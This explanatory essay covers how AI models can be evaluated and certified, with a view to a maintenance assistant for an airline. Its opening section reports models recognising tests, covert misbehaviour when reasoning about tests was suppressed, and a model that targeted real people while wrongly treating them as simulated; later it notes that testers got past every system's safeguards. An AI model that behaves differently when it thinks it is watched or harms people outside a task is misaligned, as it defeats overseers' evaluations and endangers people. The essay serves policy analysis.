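Models are already fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of three large developers did best in its family. The benchmark measures how well models recognise tests when asked, not how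 often they consider the possibility unprompted. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered unprompted that it might be under evaluation.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and the evidence on how much it does is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about tests led to more covert misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing such reasoning had small effects at most on models whose weights are public. Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*,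 Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which a model targeted real people outside the exercise. In reruns, it often reasoned, without valid grounds, that such people were part of a simulation.

Test results can still represent real use even if the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task alone makes a model suspect a test, the model will also suspect one when the same task comes up in use. The problem is cues that exist only in the test, such as an invented company with three employees and no old emails.

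A tester can replay the same tasks with those cues removed and see whether behaviour changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues build an audit procedure around this but have so far applied it only to published incidents. The procedure needs a realistic picture of how people use the model, and if a task exists only as a test, there is nothing to compare it with. For now, bad behaviour in a test is good evidence that a model can behave badly, but good behaviour is weaker evidence that it won't, so such tests are better for rejecting a model than for approving one.

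### What stands in for certification?

No one currently gives independent written assurance that a general-purpose model meets specified safety requirements. Several partial substitutes exist or are under discussion:

| Arrangement | What it can confirm | What it leaves unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | What the developer says it measured on a particular version | Whether an outsider would get the same results |
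| EU duties for general-purpose models | That the developer has documented the model and, for the most powerful ones, evaluated its risks | That the model is safe enough for a particular job |
| Government testing | Whether testers could make one version do specific harmful things | Other behaviour, and later versions |
| Outside testing by agreement with the developer | The model's abilities in the agreed subject | Everything outside that subject |
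| Proposed audits | Whether the developer's claims match its confidential evidence | Risks on which the developer makes no claim, unless a standard covers them |

Developers usually publish a report called a system card with a major model. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic is unusually frank about test recognition. It examined the model's internal calculations during its behavioural audit and judged that recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card contains little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, so a reader can't correct the other results for it. Figures can also change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that this happened with OpenAI's figures for its Astra model.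 An assessor would therefore need a dated copy of the card.

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are separate from its route for high-risk systems. All developers must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document training and testing and inform companies that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. No outside body has to approve the model before release. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors. That reading fits the voluntary code better than the Act,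 because the code generally expects outside evaluators for the most powerful models, with exceptions.

Governments also test models' robustness to hostile inputs, with sobering results. UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which is a big improvement but not much protection against a determined attacker. The institute doesn't issue certificates, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. It hopes instead to help establish good practice that could later become formal standards.

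METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, works by agreement with developers. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also had ten business days of access to the model, in which it ran a few tests of its own. METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, so the result doesn't indicate whether a mechanic should trust it. For Mythos 5.2, METR again worked without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR discloses all this, but it lacks an aviation authority's power to demand evidence and refuse approval.

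*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the most developed proposal for going further. It was published with the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check the developer's claims, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a system up to continuous verification that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. Fortune describes level 1 as similar to existing outside testing, with limited access. The levels measure how thorough the checking is, so a high level would not by itself mean that a model is safe. Hardly any of the relevant standards exist yet, which would also be a problem for auditors.

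### Certify the application or the developer?

One position is that only a bounded application can be certified. The airline would restrict its assistant to questions about one aircraft type and connect it to the approved manual. Conventional software would then check that every torque figure appears on the cited page and that the page applies to this aircraft. With these limits, the assistant has a stated function, and the airline can define most wrong answers and test the assistant on a few thousand questions from its own mechanics. The language model is then an untrusted component in a system of otherwise trusted ones, as in runtime assurance.

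However, the model inside the assistant keeps all its other abilities, and instructing it to stick to maintenance is a weak safeguard because testers have got around the safeguards of every system they tried. The model's developer may also replace it with a new version that the airline has never tested. Conventional software can address part of the problem, for example by blocking any answer without a matching manual page and preventing the assistant from ordering parts or signing off repairs. But these limits remove much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive, and they don't stop people from using the same model elsewhere to plan a cyberattack.

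The other position is that an auditor can certify the developer and its processes. A model with thousands of uses and frequent new versions is poorly suited to certification, but the company that trains it has fairly stable procedures for testing, security and handling incidents. One thorough audit could help every customer, and it could address dangers that arise before release, which a customer such as an airline cannot examine.

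But good procedures don't guarantee a good model, just as a certificate for a hospital camera maker's management system doesn't show how many falls the camera misses. A developer can follow its testing procedure exactly and still learn little if its models recognise the tests. Under the 2026 proposal, auditors would examine systems as well as paperwork, which weakens the objection, but they would still depend on the same tests.

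When a wrong answer can kill someone, the first position is more convincing, because the airline can state what has to go right and check it. Auditing the developer would also be useful, for instance to confirm that the airline will hear about a new version before its mechanics start using it.

### How do aviation regulators plan to treat language models?

EASA's current plans favour bounded applications. Its proposed specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency will later extend them to other kinds of AI, including generative AI, which includes language models. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in September 2026. It also suggested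 that authorities ask every applicant what a system is for, what its limits are and what it should not be used for. The first issue of the draft industry standard ED-324 would not help an applicant with a typical language model, because it excludes reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train such models.

Language models will probably reach aviation first as office and workshop tools, and authorities could already apply an EASA principle to them. A tool may need no qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its job, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk. The airline's assistant may therefore need no qualification if the mechanic looks up every torque figure in the manual. However, EASA warns that placing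 a human "in the loop" is not enough, and a mechanic who has seen 500 correct figures in a row may well stop looking them up.
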